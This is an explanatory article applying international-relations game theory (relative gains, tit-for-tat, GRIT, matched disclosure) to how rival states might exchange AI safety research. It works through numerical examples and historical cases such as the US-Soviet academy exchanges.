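# Reciprocal and Staged Exchange of AI Safety Research Between Rival States

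## Why a state may refuse an exchange that would make both sides safer

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, techniques for keeping a system within its operators' instructions, and reports on accidents and near misses. Much of this knowledge is as useful in one country as in another. A test that exposes a hidden fault in an American system may well expose the same fault in a Chinese one, if Chinese researchers have access to the test.

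Safety cooperation between states means sharing AI safety research across borders to make accidents, misuse and loss of control less likely. In a reciprocal exchange, both states share their research, and staging the exchange spreads it over time so that neither hands over everything at once. Close allies can often do without these precautions. But a state may refuse an exchange with a rival because the rival would gain more, even if the state accepts that the exchange would make it safer.

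Political scientists discuss this refusal in terms of absolute and relative gains. A state's absolute gain is how much better off an exchange leaves it, whatever the other side gets. Its relative gain is how much it gains compared with its rival. *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996), an article in *International Journal*, adds that absolute gains can in theory be measured objectively, while relative gains are harder to assess. This difficulty is severe with AI, because a state that hands over a test method knows roughly what it gave up but has to guess what the method is worth inside a rival's secret programme.

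### Grieco's formula

The argument took its modern form in a debate of the 1980s. The "neoliberal institutionalists", including Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, held that states can cooperate even under anarchy, which in this field means that no government stands above them. They saw cheating as the obstacle, because no court enforces a treaty and a state that keeps its promise may find that the other has not. They thought repeated dealings and international institutions could make cheating unprofitable.

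In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) replied that more optimistic accounts of cooperation had misread the realist tradition, which treats world politics as a struggle for security among states with nobody to protect them. Realists argue that a state may fear even a partner that does not cheat, if that partner grows faster. An Open University course on China and the United States quotes Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the period, who argued that even large gains for both parties may not bring them together "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

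Grieco put the idea into a short formula for the utility U that a state gets from cooperating:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain and W is its rival's. The relative-gains weight, k, is how much the state minds each unit by which its rival gains more than it does. At k = 0 the state does not care about this gap, and at k = 1 each unit of the gap cancels one unit of the state's own gain. When the state gains more than its rival, the gap adds to its utility instead.

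Grieco thought k is always above zero, even between allies. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of student notes on his article, this weight is lower among long-term allies and higher for a state in decline or where gains convert easily into military power.

Grieco also wrote that a state will decline or leave an arrangement whenever it believes its partners are gaining more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that this rule is stricter than the formula, which allows a state to dislike its partner's larger gain and still cooperate. Suppose a state expects 25 units from cooperation and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains 35 more. Under the formula with k = 0.7, its utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it narrowly chooses to cooperate. Lieshout considered this a defect in the formula,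 given what Grieco meant to show. It could equally be a defect in the verbal rule, which amounts to an infinitely large k, since hardly any state behaves as though an ally's extra gain outweighed every benefit of its own.

### The unequal exchange

A simple model helps explain the refusal. A disclosure is one item handed over, such as a method, a test result or an incident report. The receiver gains b and the giver loses c, which may be staff time, secrecy or its lead. A state that gives one disclosure and receives one nets b − c.

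Suppose states A and B each give the other one item, which lowers the giver's utility by 1. The item A receives is worth 2 to A, and the item B receives is worth 4 to B, perhaps because B's safety work is further behind. A nets 1 and B nets 3, so A would agree if it cared only about absolute gains. With a weight of k on relative gains, A's utility is 1 − k(3 − 1), or 1 − 2k. If k exceeds 0.5, this is negative and A refuses, giving up a gain of 1 to deny B a gain of 3.

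B's utility from the same deal is 3 + 2k, so B likes the exchange more the more it cares about relative position. B's enthusiasm therefore gives A a reason to be suspicious, since A cannot observe what its item is worth to B. If the item is worth 3 to B rather than 4, A should accept at any k up to 1; if it is worth 5, A should accept only up to 1/3. In general, the highest k at which A should accept is its own gain divided by the difference between the two gains, V/(W − V). Matched disclosure addresses how the two might rearrange an unequal deal so that A accepts it.

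A's refusal is ambiguous, however. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post on bargaining between states, argues that dividing a good is always a relative matter and that the usual distinction between absolute and relative gains hides this. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border. China kept what it held and India got less than it wanted, which is a loss for India compared with what it could conceivably have obtained, whatever goodwill followed. On this reading, the exchange between A and B creates 4 units, of which A gets 1. Even with k at zero, A might refuse in the hope of a better offer. From outside, a state that is bargaining hard looks the same as one that truly prefers no deal. If B declares its offer final, the bargainer may give in, but a state with k above 0.5 will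 not.

Lieshout also objected that Grieco had not considered what happens if the state refuses. A state may loathe the fact that its ally gains far more from an alliance and still join, if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. The model can account for this without changes, since absolute gains here are gains compared with no exchange. Suppose the exchange also lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both states equally, and that this is worth 1 to each. A now gains 2 and B gains 4. The gap is still 2, but A's utility has risen to 2 − 2k, so A refuses only if k exceeds 1. In this example, the shared danger doubles the level of rivalry at which A will still accept the exchange, but only if A believes that the danger is real and that the exchange reduces it.

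### Three fears

"Fear of the other side" covers at least three things, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

One reason to refuse is that the other state may take the research and give nothing in return. This can happen even when the two items are equally valuable. Suppose handing over an item lowers the giver's utility by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, and each state decides separately whether to hand its item over. State A's utility is then 1 if both states hand over their items, −1 if only A does, 2 if only B does, and 0 if neither does.

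| Outcome | A's utility at k = 0 | A's utility at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 1 | 1 |
| A gives, B withholds | −1 | −2.5 |
| A withholds, B gives | 2 | 3.5 |
| Neither gives | 0 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by withholding whether or not the other gives, but both end up worse off than if both had given. Concern for relative gains doesn't change the value of an honest exchange, because neither state gains more than the other when both give. But it increases the extra gain A gets by cheating an honest partner from 1 to 2.5, and A's loss from an unreturned gift grows by the same amount. A needs a way to penalize withholding or to keep the first loss small.

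A second fear is that the other side will keep its word and still gain more, as in the unequal exchange above. Inspections and threats of retaliation don't help A here, because B has done nothing wrong. A will accept the exchange only if the terms change or if k, the weight A gives to the gap in gains, falls.

The third reason is that the material reveals or advances something beyond safety. A report on how A's system failed may show B where A's systems are weak. If this raises A's true cost in the equal exchange from 1 to 3, A nets −1 and refuses even at k = 0, although B has cheated nobody and gained no more safety than A did. The material may also add to B's abilities, since a technique that makes a system more dependable could also make it more useful as a weapon. If that raises the item's worth to B from 2 to 6, B nets 5, and A, which would have accepted the equal exchange at any k,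 now refuses when k is above 0.25. A remedy has to limit what the material contains or who sees it. Reciprocity is not enough, because B can return an item of the same kind, on time and in good faith, and still know A's weaknesses.

### When the gap should matter

So far, A's value of k has been taken as given. Much of the debate after 1988 was about what determines it. This matters because designers of an exchange have more options if k depends on circumstances than if it is a fixed trait of states.

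*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, especially whether force is a usable option. Earlier writers had explained the disagreement between the two schools by their different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's simple game, two states that each care only about their own outcome cooperate today, knowing that either may attack tomorrow. If an attacker would suffer little enough damage for war to be a serious option, the state that gained more today can use its lead against the other, so both act as if they cared strongly about relative gains. If war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, the gap no longer matters. An essay published by E-International Relations draws the same contrast and adds that globalisation is pushing the world towards the second, more peaceful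 case. That claim is less certain, because trade may make war more damaging to those who fight it, but a new military technology can make it less so.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors but matters much less when there are more than two. An example much simpler than his analysis shows why. Suppose A compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. In the unequal exchange, B is the only rival, so the gap is 2 and A's breaking point is k = 0.5. If a third state takes no part and gains nothing, the rivals' average drops from 3 to 1.5 and the gap to 0.5, so A accepts at any k up to 2. With two such bystanders the gap disappears, because A gains less than B but more than both of them.

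This works only if the bystanders don't share in the gains. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, claims that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods, which benefit everyone once anyone supplies them. The claim rests on its author's own master's dissertation, which is weak support, but an example shows how it could be true. If A publishes its safety method to the world and every rival nets 3 while A nets 1, the rivals' average is 3 however many there are, and the breaking point returns to 0.5. A state that worries about its rank might therefore agree to a private exchange but refuse to publish.

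Snidal attached a second condition, which is that relative gains matter much more when the situation is already a prisoner's dilemma in absolute terms. Sharing safety material may not always create such a dilemma. Suppose B's accidents would spill over onto A, so that A and B would each gain 2 from B using A's method. A loses 1 by handing the method over, so A nets 1 and B nets 2. Since B's net gain is larger by 1, A's utility is 1 − k. A should hand the method over for nothing in return unless k is above 1.

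In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco accused Snidal of relying on assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by defending the value of trying out different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal added a proof meant to show that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

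The debate over whether relative gains matter less as the number of states grows is secondary for two AI powers, since Snidal himself accepts that they are a serious obstacle when there are only two states. In his model, the obstacle shrinks only to the extent that each power also cares about its position relative to third states. If Washington and Beijing compare themselves mainly with each other, third states make little difference. Lieshout argues that states are less sensitive to gaps in gains when their capabilities differ, which suggests that a close race is worse for cooperation than a lopsided one.

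The disagreement between Grieco and Powell matters more in practice. In Grieco's view, two rivals in a technology that bears on their security will bring a substantial k, or sensitivity to relative gains, to every exchange, including harmless ones, and an agreement will last only if it keeps the gains close to balanced. In Powell's view, k depends on whether the gain from a particular exchange can later become force. Nuclear weapons make war between the two rivals ruinous, which should lower k, but AI might raise it again if a lead promised a way to win with fewer losses. k could also differ between items, from close to zero for a report on a consumer chatbot's failure to high for a method that makes autonomous weapons reliable enough to field. Powell's account seems more useful for designing an exchange because it gives a reason to choose the material carefully. But states may also mind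 falling behind for reasons other than war, such as a loss of bargaining power, and careful selection would not remove those, so Grieco's warning still applies.

Four designs are meant to reduce these fears. Two are aimed at the fear that the other side will take without giving. In tit-for-tat, a state shares first and then copies what the other side did in the previous round. In release in tranches, a state divides a larger body of material into parts and holds each one back until the other side has visibly met a condition, called a gate, which limits how much a cheat can take. Matched disclosure, in which each side gives an item that both accept as equivalent to the other's, is aimed at the fear that an honest partner will gain more. A neutral intermediary, which is a person, institution or computing protocol that both sides trust to receive, check or pass on material, is aimed mainly at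 the fear that the material will reveal more than safety information.

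## Tit-for-tat: making each disclosure depend on the last

In conditional sharing, a state keeps sharing only if its rival does something specified in return. The simplest form is tit-for-tat, in which a state shares first and then copies its rival's last move.

Suppose a round lasts three months and states A and B both follow the rule. Each hands over one item every quarter for as long as the other does. If B withholds in the third quarter, A finds out only after handing over its own item. A then withholds in the fourth quarter, whatever B does. If B shares in the fourth quarter, A resumes in the fifth, and if B withholds again, A does too. B can therefore never get more than one item ahead, and it can restart the exchange by giving one item without receiving one that quarter.

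### How much the future has to count

The threat to stop sharing only works on a state that values later rounds. How much it values them depends on its continuation factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives the next round relative to this one. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

The giver still loses c = 1 by sharing an item, but suppose the item is now worth b = 3 to the receiver, which leaves more room for rivalry than the 2 in the earlier equal exchange. If B plays tit-for-tat and A shares this quarter, A loses 1 now, and B shares next quarter when it would otherwise have withheld.

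Sharing costs A c directly. It also moves the gap between the two states by b + c in B's favour, so A's utility falls by c + k(b + c) in all. B's item next quarter does the reverse: it gives A b and moves the gap back by b + c, so A's utility rises by b + k(b + c). A multiplies that gain by δ because it has to wait for it. Sharing pays if the discounted gain is at least as large as the loss, which means

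δ ≥ θ = [(1 + k)c + kb] / [(1 + k)b + kc]

| k | Utility A loses by sharing | Utility A gains from the return | θ | Rounds A must expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 11 | 0.82 | 5.5 |

The last column converts θ into the average number of rounds, counting the present one, that A must expect the exchange to last. This assumes that A discounts the future only because the exchange might break down.

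Concern for relative gains adds the same amount, k(b + c), to the loss and to the gain. The ratio of loss to gain rises towards 1 as k grows, but stays below 1 as long as an item benefits its receiver more than sharing it harms its giver. Rivalry therefore raises the threshold θ without making exchange impossible. The threshold is also higher for less valuable material. If the item is worth only 2, θ is 0.50 at k = 0 and 0.80 at k = 1.

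In the unequal exchange described earlier, A receives an item worth 2 and B receives one worth 4. A's threshold is then (1 + 5k)/(2 + 3k), which is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.82 at k = 0.25 and exactly 1 at k = 0.5. Above k = 0.5, A would need a δ greater than 1, which no state can have. Each honest round then leaves A worse off by its own reckoning, so a longer future only adds to its losses.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found a milder version of this in a model where states care only about their own gains. If two states can do without a deal equally well, a lopsided agreement is harder to enforce than an even one, because the state that gets less has more reason to break it. In the model, a longer detection lag (the time before one side learns that the other has cheated) also makes any agreement harder to enforce.

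### Computer tournaments

Much of tit-for-tat's reputation comes from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He got the idea from computer chess, as he recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*, and invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry, and it won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 62.

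In each round, a player scored 3 points if both cooperated, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 if both defected and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Tit-for-tat can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it defects only after its opponent has. It won on total points because both players tended to score well in its matches. Axelrod counted this lack of envy among its strengths, along with never defecting first, answering a defection at once, cooperating again once the opponent did and being easy to understand.

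In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving 1980s code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate relative of it won about 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single run could easily have produced a different winner. The field also suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants knew the first tournament's result and had written cooperative programs, and players cooperated on 75 per cent of moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries.

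The matches were also very long. Axelrod set the chance of a match ending after each move at 0.346 per cent, so that half of all matches would last at least 200 moves. The five lengths he drew were somewhat shorter on average. With his payoffs, tit-for-tat needs a continuation factor of at least 0.67, and his rules implied more than 0.99. Two states exchanging one item a quarter would need fifty years to complete 200 rounds.

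Realists had a more basic objection, that the players were trying to score points and had no reason to mind if an opponent scored more. Busch and Reinhardt (1993), in *Nice Strategies in a World of Relative Gains*, tested this in a new simulated tournament. They added relative gains to the prisoner's dilemma and varied both the payoffs and Axelrod's population of strategies. Cooperation could emerge even when players cared strongly about relative gains, if the population was retaliatory enough. They concluded that the realists had overstated their case.

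A much simpler calculation than their simulation suggests why retaliation matters so much. Suppose some players use tit-for-tat, the rest always withhold, and they meet in random pairs. A tit-for-tat player gives one item to each withholder it meets and gets nothing back, but it earns 2 a round for as long as it stays paired with another tit-for-tat player. With c = 1, b = 3 and δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat does better than withholding once tit-for-tat players make up about 6 per cent of the population at k = 0. This threshold rises to 17 per cent at k = 0.5, 28 per cent at k = 1 and 50 per cent at k = 2.

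With two rival states instead of a population, the same percentages apply to A's estimate of the chance that B will reciprocate, since A is usually unsure what sort of partner B is. A state with k = 2 should open with a gift only if it thinks B is at least as likely to reciprocate as to give nothing back. This condition is hard to meet between rivals, which suggests that the Busch and Reinhardt result is less reassuring for a suspicious state than for one that already knows its rival retaliates and forgives.

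### People who play for the difference

Early laboratory experiments provide some evidence on k. Between 1959 and 1962, the American researchers Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues paid people to play simple two-person games. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits these games. In one, Game H4, each player received 4 if both cooperated. If only one cooperated, that player received 1 and the other received 3. If neither cooperated, both received nothing.

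In this game, cooperating pays a player more whatever the other does, which makes it much easier than a prisoner's dilemma. Yet in 72 per cent of plays at least one person chose the competitive option. If the two players chose independently, each chose it a little under half the time.

Grieco's formula offers one way to interpret the result. When the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 and competing is worth 3 + 2k. When the other player competes, cooperating is worth 1 − 2k and competing is worth 0. Competing is therefore the better choice in both cases once k exceeds 0.5. If so, people with no territory or security to lose often behaved as though they had a substantial k. This fits better with Grieco's view that concern about relative gains is always present than with Powell's view that it comes from the threat of force.

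That conclusion warrants caution. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* acknowledges that laboratories of the period did not routinely check whether subjects understood the payoffs. Some of the competitive choices may therefore have been due to confusion. Governments also have advisers and time to think, which the subjects lacked.

The same essay offers a different formula, in which people dislike being behind but take no pleasure in being ahead. If A takes B's item and gives nothing, Grieco's formula rewards A for the lead as well as for the item, and the reward for the lead raises θ. If A only dislikes being behind, taking without giving is worth 3 at any k, and the threshold stays at 0.33. The fear of giving first and getting nothing back is as strong as before, but reassurance might be enough to overcome it.

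### When one side misreads the other

Tit-for-tat works badly when states make mistakes. Suppose B sends a genuine test result and A's analysts wrongly conclude that it is worthless. A withholds the next quarter, while B shares as usual. The quarter after that, B withholds in reply, while A resumes sharing because B shared last time. The two then take turns withholding, and each gets an average of 1 a round instead of 2. A second misreading may return both to sharing or lead both to withhold every quarter.

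Knight and colleagues also reran the tournament with its original entrants and a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and several middling programs overtook tit-for-tat. Borufsen's program, which can recognise when it and its opponent are taking turns defecting and break the cycle, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The comparison is a little unfair to the other entrants, since many would probably have built in error correction if the rules had warned them about noise.

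A generous version of tit-for-tat overlooks some defections at random. If B shares with probability q even after A has withheld, a feud between them soon ends. But generosity weakens A's incentive to share, because A will sometimes get B's item without sharing. A still does better by sharing as long as q is no more than 1 − θ/δ. With δ = 0.9, B can forgive up to 63 per cent of lapses at k = 0, 33 per cent at k = 0.5, 21 per cent at k = 1 and 9 per cent at k = 2. Bitter rivals are probably the most likely to misread each other, but they can forgive the smallest share of lapses.

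Under contrite tit-for-tat, a state that withholds by accident accepts one round of retaliation and keeps sharing, after which both sides resume normal exchange. This makes the threat of retaliation more credible. Under plain tit-for-tat, with k = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, A can expect about 12 units if it retaliates and starts an alternating feud, but 20 if it overlooks a single lapse. A rival that calculates this may withhold in the hope that A will overlook it. If the rival is contrite, A does better by retaliating than by forgiving, because it receives one item without sharing one in return and normal exchange then resumes.

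However, contrition works only if both sides agree on who made the mistake. Agreement is easy if B knows it missed a deadline, but much harder if A thinks a test result was worthless and B thinks it was good, because neither then believes it has anything to make up for. In such disputes, the states need a way to talk before they retaliate, such as a fixed period in which A must say what it found wrong and B may explain or replace the item.

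### What retaliation cannot reach

A state can retaliate by withholding future disclosures, but its rival keeps everything it has already received, such as a test method. Tariff cuts and troop withdrawals are different because a government can reverse them.

The threshold θ allows for this, because the only punishment in the model is the loss of later items, but it assumes that those items stay valuable. As B learns from A's earlier disclosures, it may be able to produce the next one itself. If b falls from 3 to 1.5 for both sides while k stays at 0.5, θ rises from 0.60 to 0.82, so two states with a δ of 0.7 would share at first and later stop. Material that goes out of date suits the rule better than a fixed archive, because test results for this year's systems give B a reason to want next year's as well.

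Some threats to withhold are also hard to believe. If an accident in B would harm A, withholding a warning punishes A along with B. In the earlier example where B's accidents spill over, A should share its method without asking for anything in return at any k up to 1. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, similarly notes that reciprocity breaks down between adversaries with very different ethical standards if one is unwilling to do what the other did. A government that considers it wrong to withhold an urgent warning has the same problem, and would do better to exclude such warnings from the tit-for-tat and send them unconditionally.

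The rule also works poorly when the states expect the exchange to end. If both know that the twelfth round is the last, neither has a reason to share in it, because no later round depends on it. Sharing in the eleventh round then cannot affect the twelfth, so they have no reason to share in the eleventh either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even without a known last round, A will stop sharing once it thinks the chance of another round has dropped below θ. That could happen if one state gained a decisive lead in AI and no longer needed the exchange.

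Keohane points out that the argument about a known last round depends heavily on perfect information. He cites the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who showed that even a little uncertainty about the other player can make reciprocity rational in a game of known length. Suppose A thinks there is a small chance that B is a committed reciprocator. A purely self-interested B then has a reason to act like one, because cheating once would reveal that it isn't and end cooperation for the remaining rounds. Cheating becomes attractive only near the end. In Axelrod's second tournament, the players didn't know how long their matches would last, which also removed the problem. The practical equivalent for states is an agreement that renews itself unless one side gives notice, although the problem returns during the short notice period because both sides then know when the agreement will end.

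### Why a long future can delay the start

Although a longer future helps states sustain cooperation, Fearon argued that it also makes agreement harder to reach. States must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one. The more rounds they expect, the more each stands to gain from better terms, and the longer each will hold out for them.

In his model, two states can implement one of two deals, and each prefers a different one. They go without a deal until one of them gives in. Once they have agreed, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on those terms, and any detected cheating ends cooperation for good. If they do not settle at once, the average delay is

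D / [r(1 + n − D)]

where D is the difference between a state's share under the better deal and under the worse one, n is the combined yearly cost to the two states of having no deal, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. A low r means the same thing as a high δ.

Suppose the choice is between deals that split the benefits 60–40 and 40–60, so that D = 0.2, and that n = 1. The average delay is a little over a year at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, and more than two years at 5 per cent. If the choice is between 70–30 and 30–70, the delay at 10 per cent rises to two and a half years. A shared danger shortens the delay. If fear of accidents doubles n, the delay in the 60–40 case at 10 per cent falls to eight or nine months.

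Fearon also observes that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they could never enforce. Hard bargaining over an exchange of safety research may therefore be encouraging, because it suggests that both sides expect the agreement to last, while easy agreement on a grand declaration may mean that neither side expects it to last.

The model is weak in that it allows only two deals. States can usually divide things more finely, and two governments that disagree over the first item could choose a third or alternate between their preferences. Fearon accepts this, but replies that leaders often make few new offers because each one may require a fresh consensus at home. One way to avoid the delay is to fix terms for only two or three years while keeping the exchange open-ended. A state that concedes then gives up less, and both still expect later rounds in which they can punish cheating,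 but they have to bargain again whenever the terms expire.

### Going first

A state using tit-for-tat starts by sharing. But two suspicious states may each prefer to wait for the other, and if they then copy each other, both can go on withholding research forever.

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way out in the early 1960s, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Applied to safety research, it would go roughly like this:

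1. A announces that it will take a series of small steps to reduce tension, and says what the first one is and when it will happen.
2. A carries out the step on time, whether or not B has promised anything, and in a form that B can check.
3. A invites B to respond but lets B choose how.
4. If B does nothing, A continues for a few more steps. If B responds, A makes the next steps larger.
5. If B exploits the situation, A retaliates in proportion and then returns to the plan.

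Each step must be small enough that A would be safe if B ignored it. The main difference from tit-for-tat is the fourth step, in which A keeps giving for a while without any return. A can do this without losing much if the gifts are small. Suppose A offers three items a tenth of the usual size. At k = 0.5, A loses 0.9 in total, while a lasting exchange is worth 20 if δ is 0.9, so a one-in-ten chance of persuading B to reciprocate would justify the attempt. At k = 2, A loses 2.7, and the chance would have to be about one in seven, or somewhat higher once A allows for the wait. However, B's response to small gifts may be a poor guide to what it will do with large ones.

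The laboratory evidence is mixed. In one experiment, a programmed opponent retaliated against the subject's penalties and then began to make honest promises to cooperate. At first, subjects cooperated more if the retaliation had equaled their own penalty than if it had been larger or smaller. The advantage soon faded, presumably because the opponent never retaliated when subjects exploited its promises, which fits Osgood's fifth step. But promises from an opponent that had not retaliated at all were not significantly less effective, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that firmness must come first.

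Mikhail Gorbachev's policy in the late 1980s is the best-known historical test. In December 1988 he announced cuts in Soviet troop levels, and his government accepted core Western proposals in the talks on conventional forces in Europe. Collins (1999), in *Reply*, defended his earlier argument that these moves resembled GRIT and helped to end the Cold War. Jason Ralph had criticised that argument in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999). He agreed that the strategy helped to end the military conflict by making the Soviet Union more transparent, but held that the Cold War was about more than the military balance.

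The other side was slow to reciprocate, which is a problem for GRIT. RAND's paper *Gorbachev and GRIT* questions whether arms control succeeded because of the unilateral steps or in spite of them. Collins himself writes that the Reagan administration seemed intent on taking the Soviet concessions without returning them, and that it credited them to its own tough negotiating. If that is right, Washington learned from the concessions that pressure worked, the opposite of what Osgood intended. Collins adds that the West's competitive approach helps explain why Russians later felt betrayed, and that this feeling pushed moderate politicians to delay ratifying the START II arms treaty.

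A later exchange went better. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large withdrawals of shorter-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced withdrawals of his own in October. By then the Cold War was over and both governments had urgent reasons to secure those weapons, so the case is better evidence of how fast unilateral steps can work between states that already want the same thing than of whether they can win over a hostile rival.

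The Gorbachev case gives A a reason to announce, before its first disclosure, how many disclosures it will make without receiving one in return. The announcement makes it harder for B to mistake these disclosures for weakness or assume they will continue regardless. The case is also a reason to begin with material that would do little harm in B's hands, because A cannot take it back if B shares nothing in return.

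### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Everything described so far, apart from GRIT's opening gifts, is what Keohane called specific reciprocity. Particular partners exchange particular items of equivalent value, and each knows what it owes and when. Under diffuse reciprocity, a state contributes to a group because it benefits from the group as a whole, without expecting an equal return from each member or by a certain date. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had distinguished economic exchange, which has precise terms and needs little trust, from social exchange, which creates vaguer obligations.

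Scientists who publish their results and read those of others practise diffuse reciprocity, and much AI safety research already circulates in this way. It avoids several of the problems above, since nobody has to bargain over terms and one weak contribution doesn't set off a cycle of retaliation. But because no one keeps a strict account, it is also easy to read everything and publish little. A state with a high k would find that hard to accept from its main rival.

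States could use both forms, leaving general research to open publication and using tit-for-tat for more sensitive results they would otherwise keep secret. Over time, a good record in the strict exchange might allow them to track less closely whether each disclosure has been matched. At the start, though, rivals will track this closely, and A's threat to respond in kind means little until both sides agree on what counts as an equal return.

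## Matched disclosures: deciding what counts as an equal return

Under tit-for-tat, A checks only whether B shared something in the last round. In a matched disclosure, A also checks whether B shared enough, which makes this the strictest form of specific reciprocity. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each side lists items it is willing to give, describing them without revealing their content.
2. The two sides agree which items, or how many of them, count as equivalent.
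3. They hand the items over at the same moment or in turn.
4. They keep an account, so that a shortfall in one round carries over to the next.

Most of the trouble lies in the second step.

### Repairing the unequal exchange

In the unequal exchange, A's item is worth 4 to B, B's is worth only 2 to A, and each state loses 1 for every item it gives. The states can equalize their gains if B gives five items for every three of A's. A then receives 5 × 2 = 10 and loses 3, while B receives 3 × 4 = 12 and loses 5. Each gains 7, or 7/3 (about 2.3) for every item A gives. Because the gains are equal, A accepts at any k.

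The rate of five for three comes from what each item does to the gap. When A gives an item, B gains 4 and A loses 1, so the gap moves by 5 in B's favour. When B gives one, the gap moves by 2 + 1 = 3 in A's favour. Three moves of 5 cancel five moves of 3. In general, the number of items B should give for each one it receives is

(value of A's item to B + cost to A) / (value of B's item to A + cost to B)

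B nets 2.3 at the new rate, down from 3 under the original terms. It still prefers the new rate to no exchange, but it has a reason to bargain for the old one.

The two states don't need to hit the exact rate. If both have the same k, they will accept any rate between these limits:

| k | Fewest items A will accept for each of its own | Most items B will give for each of A's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
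| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |

At k = 0, almost any exchange rate is acceptable. As k rises, the upper and lower limits on the rate both approach 5/3, so a mistake in valuing the items is more likely to make the deal fail. Bitter rivals therefore need the most accurate valuations but are the least likely to believe each other's figures.

If the states take turns handing over items, the order matters too. If A gives all three of its items first, the gap reaches 15 in B's favour before B has given anything. In the order A, B, B, A, B, B, A, B, the gap never exceeds 5. Exchanging everything simultaneously removes the risk created by taking turns, although B can still hand over a worthless file.

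B may not have five items to give. A state that is behind in safety work will often have less that its rival wants, and B's fifth item is probably worth less to A than its first. B may have to make up the difference with something else, such as computing time or reports on accidents in systems that A does not operate.

### Pricing something the other side has not seen

To arrive at five for three, each state has to know what the other's items are worth to it and then admit it.

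The first difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that a buyer cannot judge a piece of knowledge before seeing it and no longer needs to pay for it afterward. If state A lets state B read a test method so that B can value it, B can call the method worthless and still use it. If A shows only a summary, B has to guess the method's value. Within a country, patents and contracts ease the problem because a firm that uses an idea without paying may end up in court, but rival states have no such court.

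Admitting the value is harder still, because B gains by understating it. If B claims that A's item is worth 3 to it, the formula gives a rate of four for three, and B nets 2.7 for each of A's items while A nets 1.7. If B claims a value of 2, the rate falls to one for one, and the exchange is again unequal, though it is now called matched. A has the same incentive to understate the value of B's items. Each side can also exaggerate what it loses by sharing its own items, especially when the loss is one of secrecy, which the other side cannot inspect.

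Suspicion can prevent an exchange even when nobody lies. Suppose B honestly reports a value of 4, but A assumes the true value is 6 and demands seven items in return for three. B would then net 1.7 and A 3.7, and B refuses if its own k is above 0.83.

A could propose an exchange rate instead of asking. If A wants two of B's items for one of its own and B agrees, A learns that its item is worth at least the 2 units B gives up. But the item could be worth 4 units to B, or 40. A hardly doubted that B would gain from the trade. A state with a high k wants to know how much B gains, and B's acceptance doesn't show that.

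*Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, an article in *International Negotiation*, argues that without a common measure of value it is hard to tell whether an exchange is reciprocal, and that custom then determines what people regard as fair. Negotiators tend to fall back on something they can count.

### Scientists by the month

The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran a formal exchange for three decades. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the American academies' own history, describes how they set it up in 1959 and renewed it, usually for two years at a time.

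The first agreement, which the National Research Council reprints, mostly covers numbers and expenses. Each academy would send about 20 prominent scientists over two years to lecture and observe. Annexes listed further visits by field. Six scientists from each side could do research in the other country for a total of 32 months, and 18 Soviet and 17 American scientists could make one-month visits. The sending academy paid salaries and the fare to the other country, and the host provided lodging, medical care, research materials and free use of laboratories. The academies could change the numbers only by mutual consent.

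The months matched much better than the subjects. The Soviet academy wanted to send people to study automatic control, gas dynamics, information theory and the theory of metallurgical processes. The American list included solar physics, celestial mechanics, weather prediction and the conditioned reflexes of primates. The lists overlapped a good deal, for example in cancer biochemistry, organ transplantation and influenza, but the Soviet list leaned more towards subjects with industrial or military uses.

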